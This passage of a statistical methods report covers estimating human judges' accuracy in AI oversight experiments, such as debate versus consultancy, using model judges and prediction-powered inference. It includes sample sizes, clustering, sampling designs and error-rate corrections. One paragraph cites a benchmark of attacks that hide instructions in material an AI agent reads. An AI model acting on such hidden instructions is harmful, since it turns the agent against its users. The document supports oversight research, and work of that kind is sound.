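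Two refinements made little difference. The team calculated the multiplier separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with GPT-4 as the model under test. The multiplier exceeded two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its answers always helped, but raised the multiplier only slightly above two for a model five per cent less accurate than the judge.

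The limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) also applies to oversight experiments, because it holds for any pair of right-or-wrong scores. The human verdict Y replaces the expert's mark, and F replaces the model's mark. The factor of two applies only if people and the model agree no more often than people are right. There is reason to expect this on a benchmark, because marking an answer is often about as hard as giving one. In an oversight experiment, how often the human and model judges agree is a separate matter from how often the human judges are right.

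In Rahman and colleagues' debate data, GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people 68% of the time and people were right 70% of the time, so the theorem applies. In their consultancy data, GPT-4o with a persona agreed with people 65% of the time but people were right only 60% of the time, so the theorem does not apply.

Larger savings are therefore possible in principle. If people and a model were each right on 60% of transcripts and agreed on 90%, ρ would be 0.79 and the multiplier would be 2.7. But the highest agreement Rahman and colleagues found was 68%, and the correlation does not rise just because the theorem's condition isn't met.

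### Very small calibration samples

The savings formula also assumes that the team knows the best weight λ. In practice, the team has to estimate λ from its few human verdicts, and errors in the estimate add noise. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data and very many model predictions, PPI with an estimated weight beats the human-only average only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With cross-fitting, ρ must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), because each estimate of λ uses only half the sample.

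| Human verdicts (n) | Smallest useful ρ | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Right-or-wrong verdicts have no threshold this simple, but a similar pattern holds. In an illustration with yes-or-no labels, Mani and colleagues found no single best method at n = 20. At n = 50, PPI with an estimated weight was best at all the model accuracies they considered plausible.

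A correlation just above the threshold barely increases the effective sample size. With 30 human verdicts and ρ = 0.3, the large-sample formula gives an effective sample size of 33. Mani and colleagues' exact formula for normal data gives about 31.7 without cross-fitting and 30.4 with it.

Cross-fitting is still worth using, because without it the confidence intervals are too narrow. If a team picks the λ with the smallest variance in its own sample, then reports that variance as if λ had been fixed in advance, its interval will be narrower than one based on the human verdicts alone, even when the model guesses at random and the estimate is actually less precise. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labels, 95% intervals computed without cross-fitting contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitted intervals did better.

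In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends, as rules of thumb, collecting at least 30 human labels per condition and not using PPI with fewer than 15. In Arawjo's simulations, where a model had scored 1,000 items, a ρ² of 0.4 made the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large, and a ρ² of 0.6 as informative as one about 2.3 times as large. Below a ρ² of 0.2, Arawjo recommends improving the judge or using the human labels alone. GPT-4o's ρ² in Rahman and colleagues' debates was about 0.06.

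Thirty human verdicts can be enough for the correction to work, but they are far too few to compare two protocols. With 30 human verdicts per protocol and no model verdicts, a study would have less than a 20% chance of detecting a real difference between 88% and 78%.

### Gains measured so far

Measured gains have mostly been small. The first two rows below are other teams' results, as reported by Hullman and colleagues. The last two rows follow from the observed correlations and assume a very large number of model verdicts.

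| Human data | Increase in effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 10,000 decisions in moral dilemmas (Broska and colleagues) | At most 13% |
| Two social surveys, with 100 human responses (Krsteski and colleagues) | Up to 14% |
| Verdicts after debates about COVID-19, with GPT-4o as model judge (Rahman and colleagues) | About 6% |
| Votes between chatbot answers, with GPT-5.2 as model judge (Xu and Sun) | About 3% |

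*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) is the source of the last row. It used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, to estimate how often an older version of GPT-4 won. The true figure was 76%. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human vote in 72% of these comparisons, but a rule that always picked GPT-4 would have agreed in 76%. The correlation between GPT-5.2's choices and the human votes was only 0.18, and PPI with a tuned weight was barely better than the human votes alone.

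Xu and Sun trained a classifier to predict from the text where GPT-5.2 would agree with people, and used the model's choices only there. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the same filter applies to the comparisons with and without human votes. Its error was clearly smaller than that of ordinary PPI in every setting they tried, with 100 to 500 human votes. But training the classifier also takes human votes, and a team with 200 verdicts in total has few to spare.

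Gains have been larger in some evaluations of AI systems. Dorner and colleagues reviewed earlier work that used PPI for this purpose and found that it rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it. Hullman and colleagues expect labels for texts and images to benefit more than records of human behaviour, because annotators disagree less. Verdicts in oversight experiments are probably more like records of behaviour, because readers of the same debate may make mistakes at different points.

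Newer models may predict human verdicts better, so a team should measure ρ in a pilot with the model it plans to use. The estimate will be rough. If a pilot with 50 shared transcripts gives a ρ of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, and the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.07 to 1.87. A team that plans for 1.33 may end up with too few human verdicts. Planning for the low end of the interval is safer and adds little work, since the model was not going to reduce the number of human verdicts much anyway.

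### Testing fewer protocols saves more

Suppose a team wants to compare 20 versions of debate with consultancy. If people judge all 20 versions and consultancy, each of the 21 protocols needs 218 verdicts. If model judges first reduce the 20 versions to three, people judge only four protocols, including consultancy. The table gives the total number of human verdicts with and without PPI, assuming ρ = 0.5 and very many model verdicts. The last column accounts for multiple tests by using the strictest threshold in Holm's correction, 0.05/20 or 0.05/3.

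| Design | Each test at the 5% level | Corrected for several tests |
|---|---|---|
| People judge all 20 versions | 4,578 | 8,694 |
| The same, with PPI | 3,434 | 6,521 |
| People judge three versions after a screen | 872 | 1,160 |
| The same, with PPI | 654 | 870 |

Screening cuts the number of human verdicts needed by 81% without the correction and by 87% with it, because running fewer tests also allows a less strict threshold. PPI at ρ = 0.5 cuts the number by 25% in either case, and it would need a ρ of about 0.9 to match screening. If the team screens down to three versions, the saving from PPI at ρ = 0.5 is just enough to offset the extra verdicts that correcting for three tests requires.

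The table leaves out the risk that the screen drops the best version. With an effect correlation r of 0.5, the best of the three versions that pass the screen has an expected human effect about 7.5 points above the average version, while the best of all 20 would be 9.3 points above it. Both figures assume exact human measurements.

A fairer comparison gives both designs the same number of human verdicts. Suppose the team has 654 for the versions of debate, not counting those for consultancy, and accuracy is around 80%. If the team spreads them over all 20 versions, each gets about 33, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of seven points, which is more than the five-point standard deviation of the true effects. The version with the highest measured accuracy would then be about 5.4 points better than the average one. If the team instead uses the same verdicts on the three versions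 that pass a screen with r = 0.5, the one that scores highest would be about 6.9 points better than average. Screening gives the better result as long as r is above roughly 0.25. If the models' ranking were unrelated to the human one, the gain from screening would fall to about 3.7 points, and the team would do better to spread its verdicts over all 20.

A team can also use the savings to look for smaller effects. Testing every version for a ten-point difference would take 4,578 verdicts. Split evenly among the three surviving versions and consultancy, that is more than 1,100 each, which is enough to detect a rise from 80% to 84.7% without PPI.

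## Choosing the human judges and the transcripts they read

The sample sizes calculated so far are for independent human verdicts. In practice, one judge gives many verdicts, and several judges answer the same question. Verdicts that share a judge or a question tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 of them carry less information about human accuracy than 1,000 independent verdicts would.

### Many verdicts from few judges

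If each judge gives m verdicts under a protocol, and c is the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of verdicts by it gives the effective sample size. With c = 0, judges do not differ in accuracy, and the effective sample size equals the number of verdicts. With c = 1, each judge is either always right or always wrong, so m verdicts from one judge carry only as much information as a single verdict.

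Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from 21 judges in their main test. They compared four protocols: debate and consultancy, each with and without the human judge taking part in the exchange. An even split would give about 238 verdicts per protocol, or about 11 from each judge. If the correlation c is 0.05, the design effect is about 1.52 and the 238 verdicts are equivalent to about 157 independent ones. At 88% accuracy, even this small correlation means that the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about seven points.

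Each additional verdict from the same judges adds less to the effective sample size. With 50 verdicts each, the 21 judges would give 1,050 verdicts, equivalent to about 304 independent ones. The effective sample size could never exceed 21/0.05, or 420, however many verdicts they gave.

The analysis also has to allow for this, for example by resampling whole judges, with all their verdicts, when computing a confidence interval. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* treats other groups similarly. Its tests count people who discussed a debate in the same room as one cluster, and one of its intervals comes from resampling whole topics. That interval is rough because it rests on only ten topics.

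PPI does not remove the problem, because its variance depends on Y − λF, and those values cluster too. Model verdicts can account for differences in how hard the questions are, but not in how skilled the human judges are.

### Shared questions and transcripts

Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every judge, so no two of their verdicts shared a transcript. They did share questions. The test had only 47, and each received between four and eight verdicts per protocol. If two verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect becomes

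1 + 10.3 × 0.05 + 4.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1.92,

and the 238 verdicts are worth about 124. Unlimited verdicts from the same 21 judges on the same 47 questions would be worth only about 220.

The 0.1 is a guess, but one result suggests the true figure is well below 1. When Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' verdicts on a question, weighting them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to 95–98%. Pooling could not have helped if the judges had all failed on the same questions. The team could not tell how much of the gain came from differences between judges rather than differences between the debates they read.

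Having several people read the same transcript also reduces the effective sample size. In the earlier example where readers find half the debates easy and half hard, two verdicts on the same transcript have a correlation of 0.14. If five people read each of 40 debates, their 200 verdicts estimate accuracy about as precisely as 128 independent verdicts would. A team that wants to estimate human accuracy should therefore give each person different transcripts, apart from a few that two people read to measure how often people agree.

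The number of questions also limits what a study can show about other material. The stories Khan and colleagues used came mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the team kept a question only if fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds to search the story answered it correctly. More judges would give a better estimate of accuracy on such questions, but would not show how accurate judges are in debates on medical evidence.

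When several measurements belong to one unit, it is often simplest to combine them before analyzing them. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, does this for a search engine. People mark each result as relevant or irrelevant, but the aim is to estimate the share of relevant results per query. Divekar turns the marks into one score per query and applies PPI to the queries, so 30 annotated queries count as 30 observations, however many results people marked. An oversight team with several questions per story could also average over each story. This matters for model verdicts too, because Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions per story in their model-only experiments.

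### Every protocol for each judge, or one verdict per person

All 21 judges worked under all four protocols, which makes comparisons between protocols more precise but doesn't improve the estimate of accuracy under each one. A judge who is better than average raises the scores of both debate and consultancy, so the advantage cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose that 21 judges give 238 verdicts on debates and another 21 give 238 on consultancies. With c = 0.05 and accuracies of 88% and 78%, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 4.2 points. If a single panel of 21 gives all 476 verdicts, and judges who are better than average at one protocol are better by the same amount at the other, the standard error falls to 3.4 points, the same as if the verdicts were independent.

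The cancellation is probably incomplete in practice. Khan and colleagues found that their judges differed much more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some were far better at resisting a consultant who was wrong. If judges' advantages under the two protocols have a correlation of only 0.5, the standard error is 3.8 points.

A judge cannot see the same story twice, so each judge can answer a given question under only one protocol. Khan and colleagues used a Latin square, which rotates the protocols across the questions. One judge gets question 1 as a debate and question 2 as a consultancy, the next gets the reverse, and across the panel each question appears under each protocol about equally often. They also randomised the order of each judge's questions, which keeps practice from favouring one protocol. In Rahman and colleagues' study, everyone did consultancy first.

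Judges can also learn the design of the experiment. If exactly half of each judge's consultants defended the right answer, a judge who had believed the first several would have reason to doubt the next. Khan and colleagues therefore chose each consultant's side at random, without balancing the total for each judge. They averaged accuracy with right consultants and accuracy with wrong ones, so that a judge's uneven share of the two would not distort the result. After the training week, they stopped telling judges whether their answers were correct, to limit learning.

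Collecting one verdict per person largely avoids these difficulties. The 2026 study gave each participant a single debate so that one debate could not influence the verdict on another. With this design, verdicts don't cluster by judge, and the team can use the same question under every protocol, with new people each time. But the judges are beginners, and the team has to recruit and instruct someone for every verdict.

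The better choice depends on what it costs to prepare a judge. If preparation costs as much as k verdicts, the most precise estimate of one protocol for a given budget comes from about

m = √(k(1 − c)/c)

verdicts per judge. With c = 0.05 and a short briefing that costs as much as four verdicts, m is about 9. Khan and colleagues' judges answered 48 practice questions before the experiments, which comes to 12 for each of the four protocols and gives an m of about 15. The 11 verdicts that each judge gave per protocol are not far from that. A study with no training to speak of should have many people judge one or two transcripts each.

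### Which transcripts people should read

The simplest rule is to choose transcripts at random. Arawjo adds that when the experiment compares conditions on the same items, people should label the same items in every condition. A team that cannot choose transcripts at random should disclose this and prefer paired tests, which were the most robust to non-random selection in Arawjo's simulations.

Random draws can seem wasteful because people spend most of their time on transcripts about which the models already agree. Suppose three model judges have read 1,000 debates and are unanimous on 800 and divided on 200. People would be right in 92% of the unanimous debates and 60% of the disputed ones, so human accuracy across all the debates is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 60% = 85.6%. The team can collect at most 200 human verdicts, assumed here to be independent.

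| Debates that people read | Weighted? | Average estimate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | Not needed | 85.6 | 2.5 |
| 160 unanimous, 40 disputed | Not needed | 85.6 | 2.3 |
| 138 unanimous, 62 disputed | Yes | 85.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 of each | Yes | 85.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 of each | No | 76.0 | 2.8 |
| All 200 disputed | No weights possible | 60.0 | 3.5 |

Reading only the disputed debates gives an estimate that is 25.6 points too low, and PPI cannot correct this error. If the majority of the models is right in 85% of the unanimous debates and 50% of the disputed ones, PPI with λ = 1 gives 60 + (85 − 50) = 95%, which is almost ten points too high. The correction wrongly assumes that the model judge differs from people by the same amount in both sets of debates.

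Sampling from both groups, or strata, solves the problem as long as each stratum is weighted by its share of all debates. The gain in precision is modest. The best split in the table is as precise as 248 random verdicts, but it requires the team to know in advance how often people will be right in each stratum. The even split with weights is as precise as 217, less than the 231 from keeping the strata in their natural proportions. Kim also found small savings.

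The human variances are unknown at the start, so a team needs a substitute for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups items by the model judge's confidence and sends people more items from the strata where the model is less certain. A small minimum value for the uncertainty ensures that people still judge some items from a stratum where the model is always certain. This matters a lot in an oversight experiment, because a strong model that could already answer the question may be certain even when the debate misleads most people who read it.

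*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, combines the two aims. For its human check, it sampled 119 of the agents' recorded runs at random, in proportion to the types of model, defence and attack, and another 100 from runs on which the model judges disagreed. It recorded each run's probability of selection, which is needed to weight the sample when estimating results for all runs. In this sample, a single small model judge found only 60% of the successful attacks that people identified, while the committee of judges found 95%. Disputed runs make up nearly half of the sample, so the single judge probably does better than 60% on ordinary runs.

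*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compares its model judge with expert labels on 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly over the scores the judge had given. This ensures that experts check borderline cases. The team notes that the resulting agreement describes the validation sample, not the judge's average performance.

Active sampling gives each transcript its own probability of being read by a person, instead of grouping transcripts into strata. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) summarises one such method, Zrnic and Candès's *active statistical inference*, which sets this probability according to the model's uncertainty. A random draw then decides whether a person reads the transcript, and each verdict is weighted by the inverse of that probability. If people read disputed debates with probability 0.5 and unanimous ones with probability 0.125,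 a verdict on a disputed debate counts as two debates and a verdict on a unanimous one counts as eight. PPI can apply the same weights to Y − λF on the debates that people read.

Every transcript needs some chance of selection, and that chance should not be tiny. If a transcript had a selection probability of 0.01, its verdict would be weighted to represent 100 debates, so a single surprising mistake could shift the estimate substantially.

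Another approach is to choose a fixed subset that looks representative. *Metric Match* (2026) uses several models' scores to pick the texts that people will label, and is designed more for an accurate single estimate than for a valid confidence interval. That may suit a quick check of a model judge. For a claim about human accuracy, the unknown selection probabilities are a serious drawback, because the usual PPI interval depends on them.

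### Letting early verdicts decide where the next ones go

A team may also want to collect more human verdicts on protocols that look promising. This can bias the results even if the transcripts within each protocol are chosen at random. Suppose people are right 80% of the time under some protocol. The team collects 20 verdicts, stops if fewer than 15 are correct, and otherwise collects 80 more. It will stop early about one time in five, and the accuracy it records in those cases will average 67%. When it continues, the later verdicts dilute any early good luck. Averaged over many such experiments, the reported accuracy is 77.9%, about two points too low.

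Websites that rank language models by human votes have this problem because they choose each pair of models partly on the basis of earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) extends PPI to such data. Its method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair, given all the data collected up to that point. It also tunes how much the model judge counts.

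The test used real prompts and answers from ten language models, with 10,000 votes per trial. A reward model, which scores answers the way people are expected to, stood in for the human voters. When the site chose pairs at random, the simulated human votes alone identified the best model with confidence in 38% of trials. Directing votes to the models that could still rank first raised this to 52%, and adding the model judge through PP-Rank raised it to 74%.

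A further test showed that the weights were essential. Nine votes in ten went to pairs among the five current leaders, and the team computed 90% confidence intervals for the differences between models. For the pair with the worst coverage, the PP-Rank interval contained the true difference in 88% of trials. The interval from PPI++, which does not account for how the site chose the pairs, almost never contained it. When the site used a rule that spread the votes almost evenly, coverage for PPI++ rose to 86%.

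Sargent and colleagues also proved that some random sampling has to continue even when a model judge is available. If the probability of showing a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of how often one model beats the other can keep improving at its usual rate. A better judge only reduces how much random sampling is needed. In a simulation with models of very different prices, using a perfect judge to cut back on random comparisons lowered costs by 53% at about the same precision. The saving was 14% with a mediocre judge and zero with a useless one.

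The same reasoning applies to the protocol the team dropped after 20 verdicts. No weighting can correct its average, because after a bad start it had no chance of receiving more verdicts. The team could randomly assign perhaps a tenth of its verdicts across all protocols and record the probability of each assignment. With only a few hundred human verdicts, it is easier to use the early ones to choose protocols and then estimate from a fixed number of new ones.

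### When the recruits differ from the people the claim is about

Randomly sampling transcripts does not help if the judges come from the wrong population, so the team has to decide which population they should represent before it can say whether its sample of judges is biased. Khan and colleagues hired fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral. The 2026 study required its Prolific participants to have a 95% approval rate on the site. Neither group represents the general public, though Khan and colleagues' judges may resemble the people a company would hire to oversee its models.

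If the judges differ from the target population in a few known characteristics, reweighting their verdicts may be enough. In Rahman and colleagues' study, for example, half the judges were sceptics, and debate's lead was 5 points for them and 15 for the others. In a population with 20% sceptics, the expected lead would be 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 points, compared with 10 in the study. Reweighting gives each sceptic's verdict a weight of 0.4 and each other verdict a weight of 1.6. Unequal weights reduce precision, and in this case the 448 debate verdicts would give about as much precision as 329 equally weighted ones.

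With many characteristics, the weights become hard to estimate. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine weights with a prediction model. A *source* sample contains the people and texts that the team has, and a *target* sample contains those the claim is about. The estimate is

θ̂ = (mean of μ on the target) + (mean of α(Y − μ) on the source).

Here μ predicts the human rating from the reader's characteristics, the text and the rating given by a language model playing that kind of reader. The weight α is large for combinations of reader and text that are common in the target but rare in the source. It is also larger when such readers often drop out, and it is zero for readers who dropped out. The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is valid if either μ or α is correct. If μ is correct, the errors Y − μ average out to zero whatever the weights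 are, and if α is correct, the second term removes any average error in μ. In large samples, moderate errors in both are also tolerable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with deliberate differences between source and target. One was fully synthetic. PRISM had real conversations with chatbots but ratings from GPT-5 instead of people, and DICES had human ratings of how harmful a chatbot's answers were. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average across all the settings they tried.

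| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Recalibrated PPI, a later variant | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, α from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, α learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ did no better than the plain human average because it corrects the model towards the people in the sample, who didn't represent the target population. The best method still fell short of 95% coverage on the only dataset with real human ratings, and its intervals there were about three times as wide as those of PPI++. Estimating α by dividing one estimated probability by another is unstable when the inputs include text. Learning the ratio in one step worked much better.

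The method works only if people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text alike in both populations. Sceptics who sign up for paid studies may be more willing to change their minds than sceptics who do not, and weights based on recorded beliefs cannot correct for that. Weighting also cannot represent a group from which the team recruited nobody. DICES had 25 ratings for each of 300 conversations, but a typical calibration sample has only about 200 verdicts in total. With a sample that small, a team can realistically adjust for only one or two characteristics that it expects to change the protocol effect, and it would do better to recruit the right proportions from the start.

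### Filtering the judges

Most studies drop some of their judges, which also changes the population. Khan and colleagues removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the others, along with everyone who wrote poor explanations. They avoided selecting on accuracy because real oversight would have no answer key for hard questions. But they later found that agreement and accuracy ranked the judges almost identically, so their 88% accuracy in debate comes from judges who were in effect selected for accuracy.

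If the true accuracies of 30 candidates have a standard deviation of nine points, filtering out the nine least accurate raises the average by about four points. The real effect would be smaller, because a 24-question trial ranks people imprecisely. The filter may also have reduced debate's lead over consultancy. Judges differed most in how well they resisted a misleading consultant, so removing the weakest probably raised accuracy more in consultancy than in debate.

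Selecting judges for agreement is risky when the population has real disagreements. In a study like Rahman and colleagues', it could exclude mostly sceptics. The remaining judges would agree with one another more often, and a model judge might match them better, but the estimate would no longer apply to a population that includes sceptics.

Attention checks can also remove people unevenly. Guerdan and colleagues note that DICES excluded 19 of its 123 raters (about 15%) for failing them. The 2026 debate study lost about a quarter of its recruits in a similar way. If long or confusing transcripts make people fail more often, a check during the task removes more judges from one protocol than from another, and the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Running the check before randomly assigning judges to protocols avoids this. For exclusions that can only happen later, the team should report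 how many people it lost under each protocol and give the results with and without those people.

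## Reusing a human calibration for protocols that people have not judged

Every design so far needs human verdicts under each protocol in the final comparison. It would be much cheaper to compare the model judge with human judges under one protocol, such as debate, and use the result to correct its verdicts under all the others. A method for this exists, but it depends on an assumption that the published debate results mostly contradict.

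### Correcting for error rates

The method comes from medicine. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to correct for a screening test's mistakes when estimating how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to model judges.

Let a be the probability that the model is right on a transcript that a person got right, P(F = 1 given Y = 1). Let b be the probability that the model is wrong where the person was wrong, P(F = 0 given Y = 0). (In earlier sections b was the model judge's bias.) The model's accuracy is then

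P(F = 1) = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ),

and solving for human accuracy gives

θ = (P(F = 1) + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

The denominator is known as Youden's J. It is 1 if the model's verdicts always match people's and 0 if the two are unrelated.

In the earlier example with 200 shared debates, a is 138/172, or 0.802, and b is 18/28, or 0.643, so J is about 0.445. Suppose the model now judges 800 consultancies that no human has judged, and is right in 65% of them. The formula gives an estimated human accuracy in consultancy of (0.65 + 0.643 − 1)/0.445, or about 66%.

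This is valid only if a and b are the same in consultancy as in debate. Lee and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for ordinary evaluation, that the judge's mistakes depend only on Y, which records whether an answer is correct. In an oversight experiment, Y records whether a person was right, so we need the strong assumption that, once we know this, the protocol and the difficulty of the question don't further affect whether the model is right.

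### How precise the correction is

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for error in a and b as well as in the model's accuracy. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance is

[P(F = 1)(1 − P(F = 1))/N + θ²a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/n₀] / J²,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of calibration transcripts that people got right and wrong. For the 800 consultancies, the standard error is about 9 points and the 95% interval runs from 48% to 84%. More than half of the variance comes from b, which rests on only 28 debates. About 27 human verdicts on consultancies would give the same precision, and at the wages Khan and colleagues paid they would cost less than $150.

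The intervals work when the assumption of equal error rates holds. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a = 0.9, b = 0.7 and 200 calibration items, they contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. The correction also stayed unbiased when accuracy was 50% in the test data and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the calibration data, whereas PPI did not. But the simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets by construction.

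Where people have judged the protocol, PPI is the better choice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even untuned PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. In their comparison on votes between chatbot answers, with 41 to 49 human votes for calibration, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction. PPI starts from the human average in the calibration sample, which the correction discards, keeping only a and b.

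*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why reusing a PPI calibration instead does not secure PPI's precision. The reused estimate for consultancy is the human average in debate plus λ times the change in the model's accuracy from debate to consultancy. If a and b are constant, the model's accuracy changes by J points for each point of change in human accuracy, so the estimate is right only when λ = 1/J. With that weight, PPI is the same as the error-rate correction. In the example, λ would be 2.25, about ten times the weight of 0.22 that was best within debate. The weight needed for reuse increases as the model matches people less well, whereas ordinary PPI gives a poor judge little weight.

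A team may only want to show that human accuracy exceeds some level. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a test of this kind for the failure rates of language models. For the 800 extra debates in the earlier example, showing that people exceed 80% would require a model accuracy of about 74% if a and b were known exactly, but 77% because they are estimates. The model scored 76.5%, so the test fails to show that people exceed 80% only because a and b are uncertain.

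Another approach is to bound the error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates accuracy and both error rates together, but restricts each rate to a range that has a 75% probability given the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% without grouping the items. In the example, the ranges would be about 0.76 to 0.83 for a and 0.53 to 0.73 for b. If they also held in consultancy, a model accuracy of 65% would be compatible with a human accuracy from 50% to 77%. These ranges account only for the small number of labels, not for a change of protocol, because the method takes its labelled and unlabelled items from the same system.

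### Do the published results fit constant error rates?

If error rates are constant and human accuracy differs by δ between two protocols, the model's accuracy must differ by Jδ. Since J cannot exceed 1, the model's accuracy cannot change by more than human accuracy does. Anyone can check this without seeing individual verdicts. The table gives the J that constant error rates would require in each of the three studies with human and model judges.

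| Study | Debate's lead with people (points) | Debate's lead with the model (points) | Required J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 10 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Rahman and colleagues (Qwen2.5-7B) | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |

No constant values of a and b fit the first two studies if their figures are taken at face value. Khan and colleagues' figures would require a to be 1.02 and b to be 2.18, but probabilities can't exceed 1. Using the correction anyway would make the distortion worse, because it divides the model's effect by J. With the example's J of 0.445, a 22-point lead under the model judge would become an estimated 49-point lead under human judges.

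Sampling error weakens this test. The 12-point gap between the human and model effects in Khan and colleagues' study has a standard error of about nine points, so the study does not rule out a J of 1, which would mean that the model always agreed with people. With a more realistic J of 0.24, the model's lead should have been about 2.4 points, which is more than two standard errors below the observed 22.

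A second check comes from the same study, in which letting the judge comment between rounds lowered model accuracy but left human accuracy unchanged. If error rates were constant, both would have stayed the same. But the two results come from different questions, which may explain the difference.

The third study passes the test, with a = 0.88 and b = 0.34. However, two protocols provide only two equations for two unknowns, so a solution will often exist by luck. Accuracy before the debate gives a third equation. People were right 41% of the time at that point, so these values of a and b predict a model accuracy of 75%, but the actual accuracy was 85%.

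Rahman and colleagues' agreement figures allow a more direct test, because J can also be calculated as Cov(Y, F)/Var(Y). For GPT-4o without a persona, J was about 0.24 in debate and close to zero in consultancy. If the verdicts are independent, the two values differ by about three standard errors. The model judged new transcripts of the same claims, which probably lowered both values. Still, the correction for consultancy would involve dividing by a number close to zero.

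A model judge's error rates can easily differ between consultancy and debate. Suppose a model accepts whatever the consultant argues, while people are right 95% of the time when the consultant is right and 61% when the consultant is wrong. If the consultant is right half the time, human accuracy is 78% and the model's is 50%. In consultancy, a is 0.61 and b is 0.89, compared with 0.80 and 0.64 in the debate example. Using the debate values to estimate human accuracy in consultancy would give 32% instead of 78%.

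Error rates also vary in ordinary evaluations. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. When a voter had preferred the rival, the judge agreed in 74%, 50% and 44% of cases for the three rivals. Each figure comes from only part of a sample of fewer than 50 votes, so some of the spread is chance.

Fiedler shows that a shared calibration can badly distort a comparison. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and two larger models marked the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. When both models shared one calibration, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected marks also put Gemma behind, but by only 12 to 13 points. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's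 answers than Qwen's (J was 0.09 against 0.38 for the first judge), and dividing by a small J magnified the mismatch.

### Small errors that depend on the protocol

Even if J approaches 1 as models improve, the remaining errors may still matter when a calibration is reused. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, study economists' use of language models to label texts and prove that limiting the size of the errors limits the bias in an estimate but does not remove it. The bias depends on whether the errors vary with the thing being compared. When the model's labels are regressed on a variable, the bias in the coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on that variable.

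If the variable differs between debate and consultancy, the result is the kind of uneven bias that more than doubled debate's lead in Khan and colleagues' data. High agreement between the model and people does not prevent it. Suppose people are right in 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies, and the model agrees with them on 90% of the transcripts in each. If every disagreement in debate is the model's mistake and every disagreement in consultancy is a human mistake, the model scores 70% in debate and 80% in consultancy, which reverses debate's ten-point lead.

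*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports the simulation mentioned earlier. When labels that were 90% accurate were treated as correct in a logistic regression, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues put the bias at roughly 30%.

Even a modest bias can make coverage this poor. With 2,000 model verdicts per protocol and accuracy around 75%, the difference between two protocols has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the judge's bias differs by three points between the protocols, the coverage of a 95% interval falls to about 40%. With 20,000 verdicts per protocol, it falls almost to zero.

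Ludwig and colleagues recommend measuring the errors on a sample labelled by people and subtracting the estimated bias. That sample has to include both conditions. For their own method, Egami and colleagues require every document to have a known, nonzero chance of receiving an expert label. They note that this excludes cases where the target documents do not exist yet when the experts do their labelling, as happens when a team invents a protocol after its calibration.

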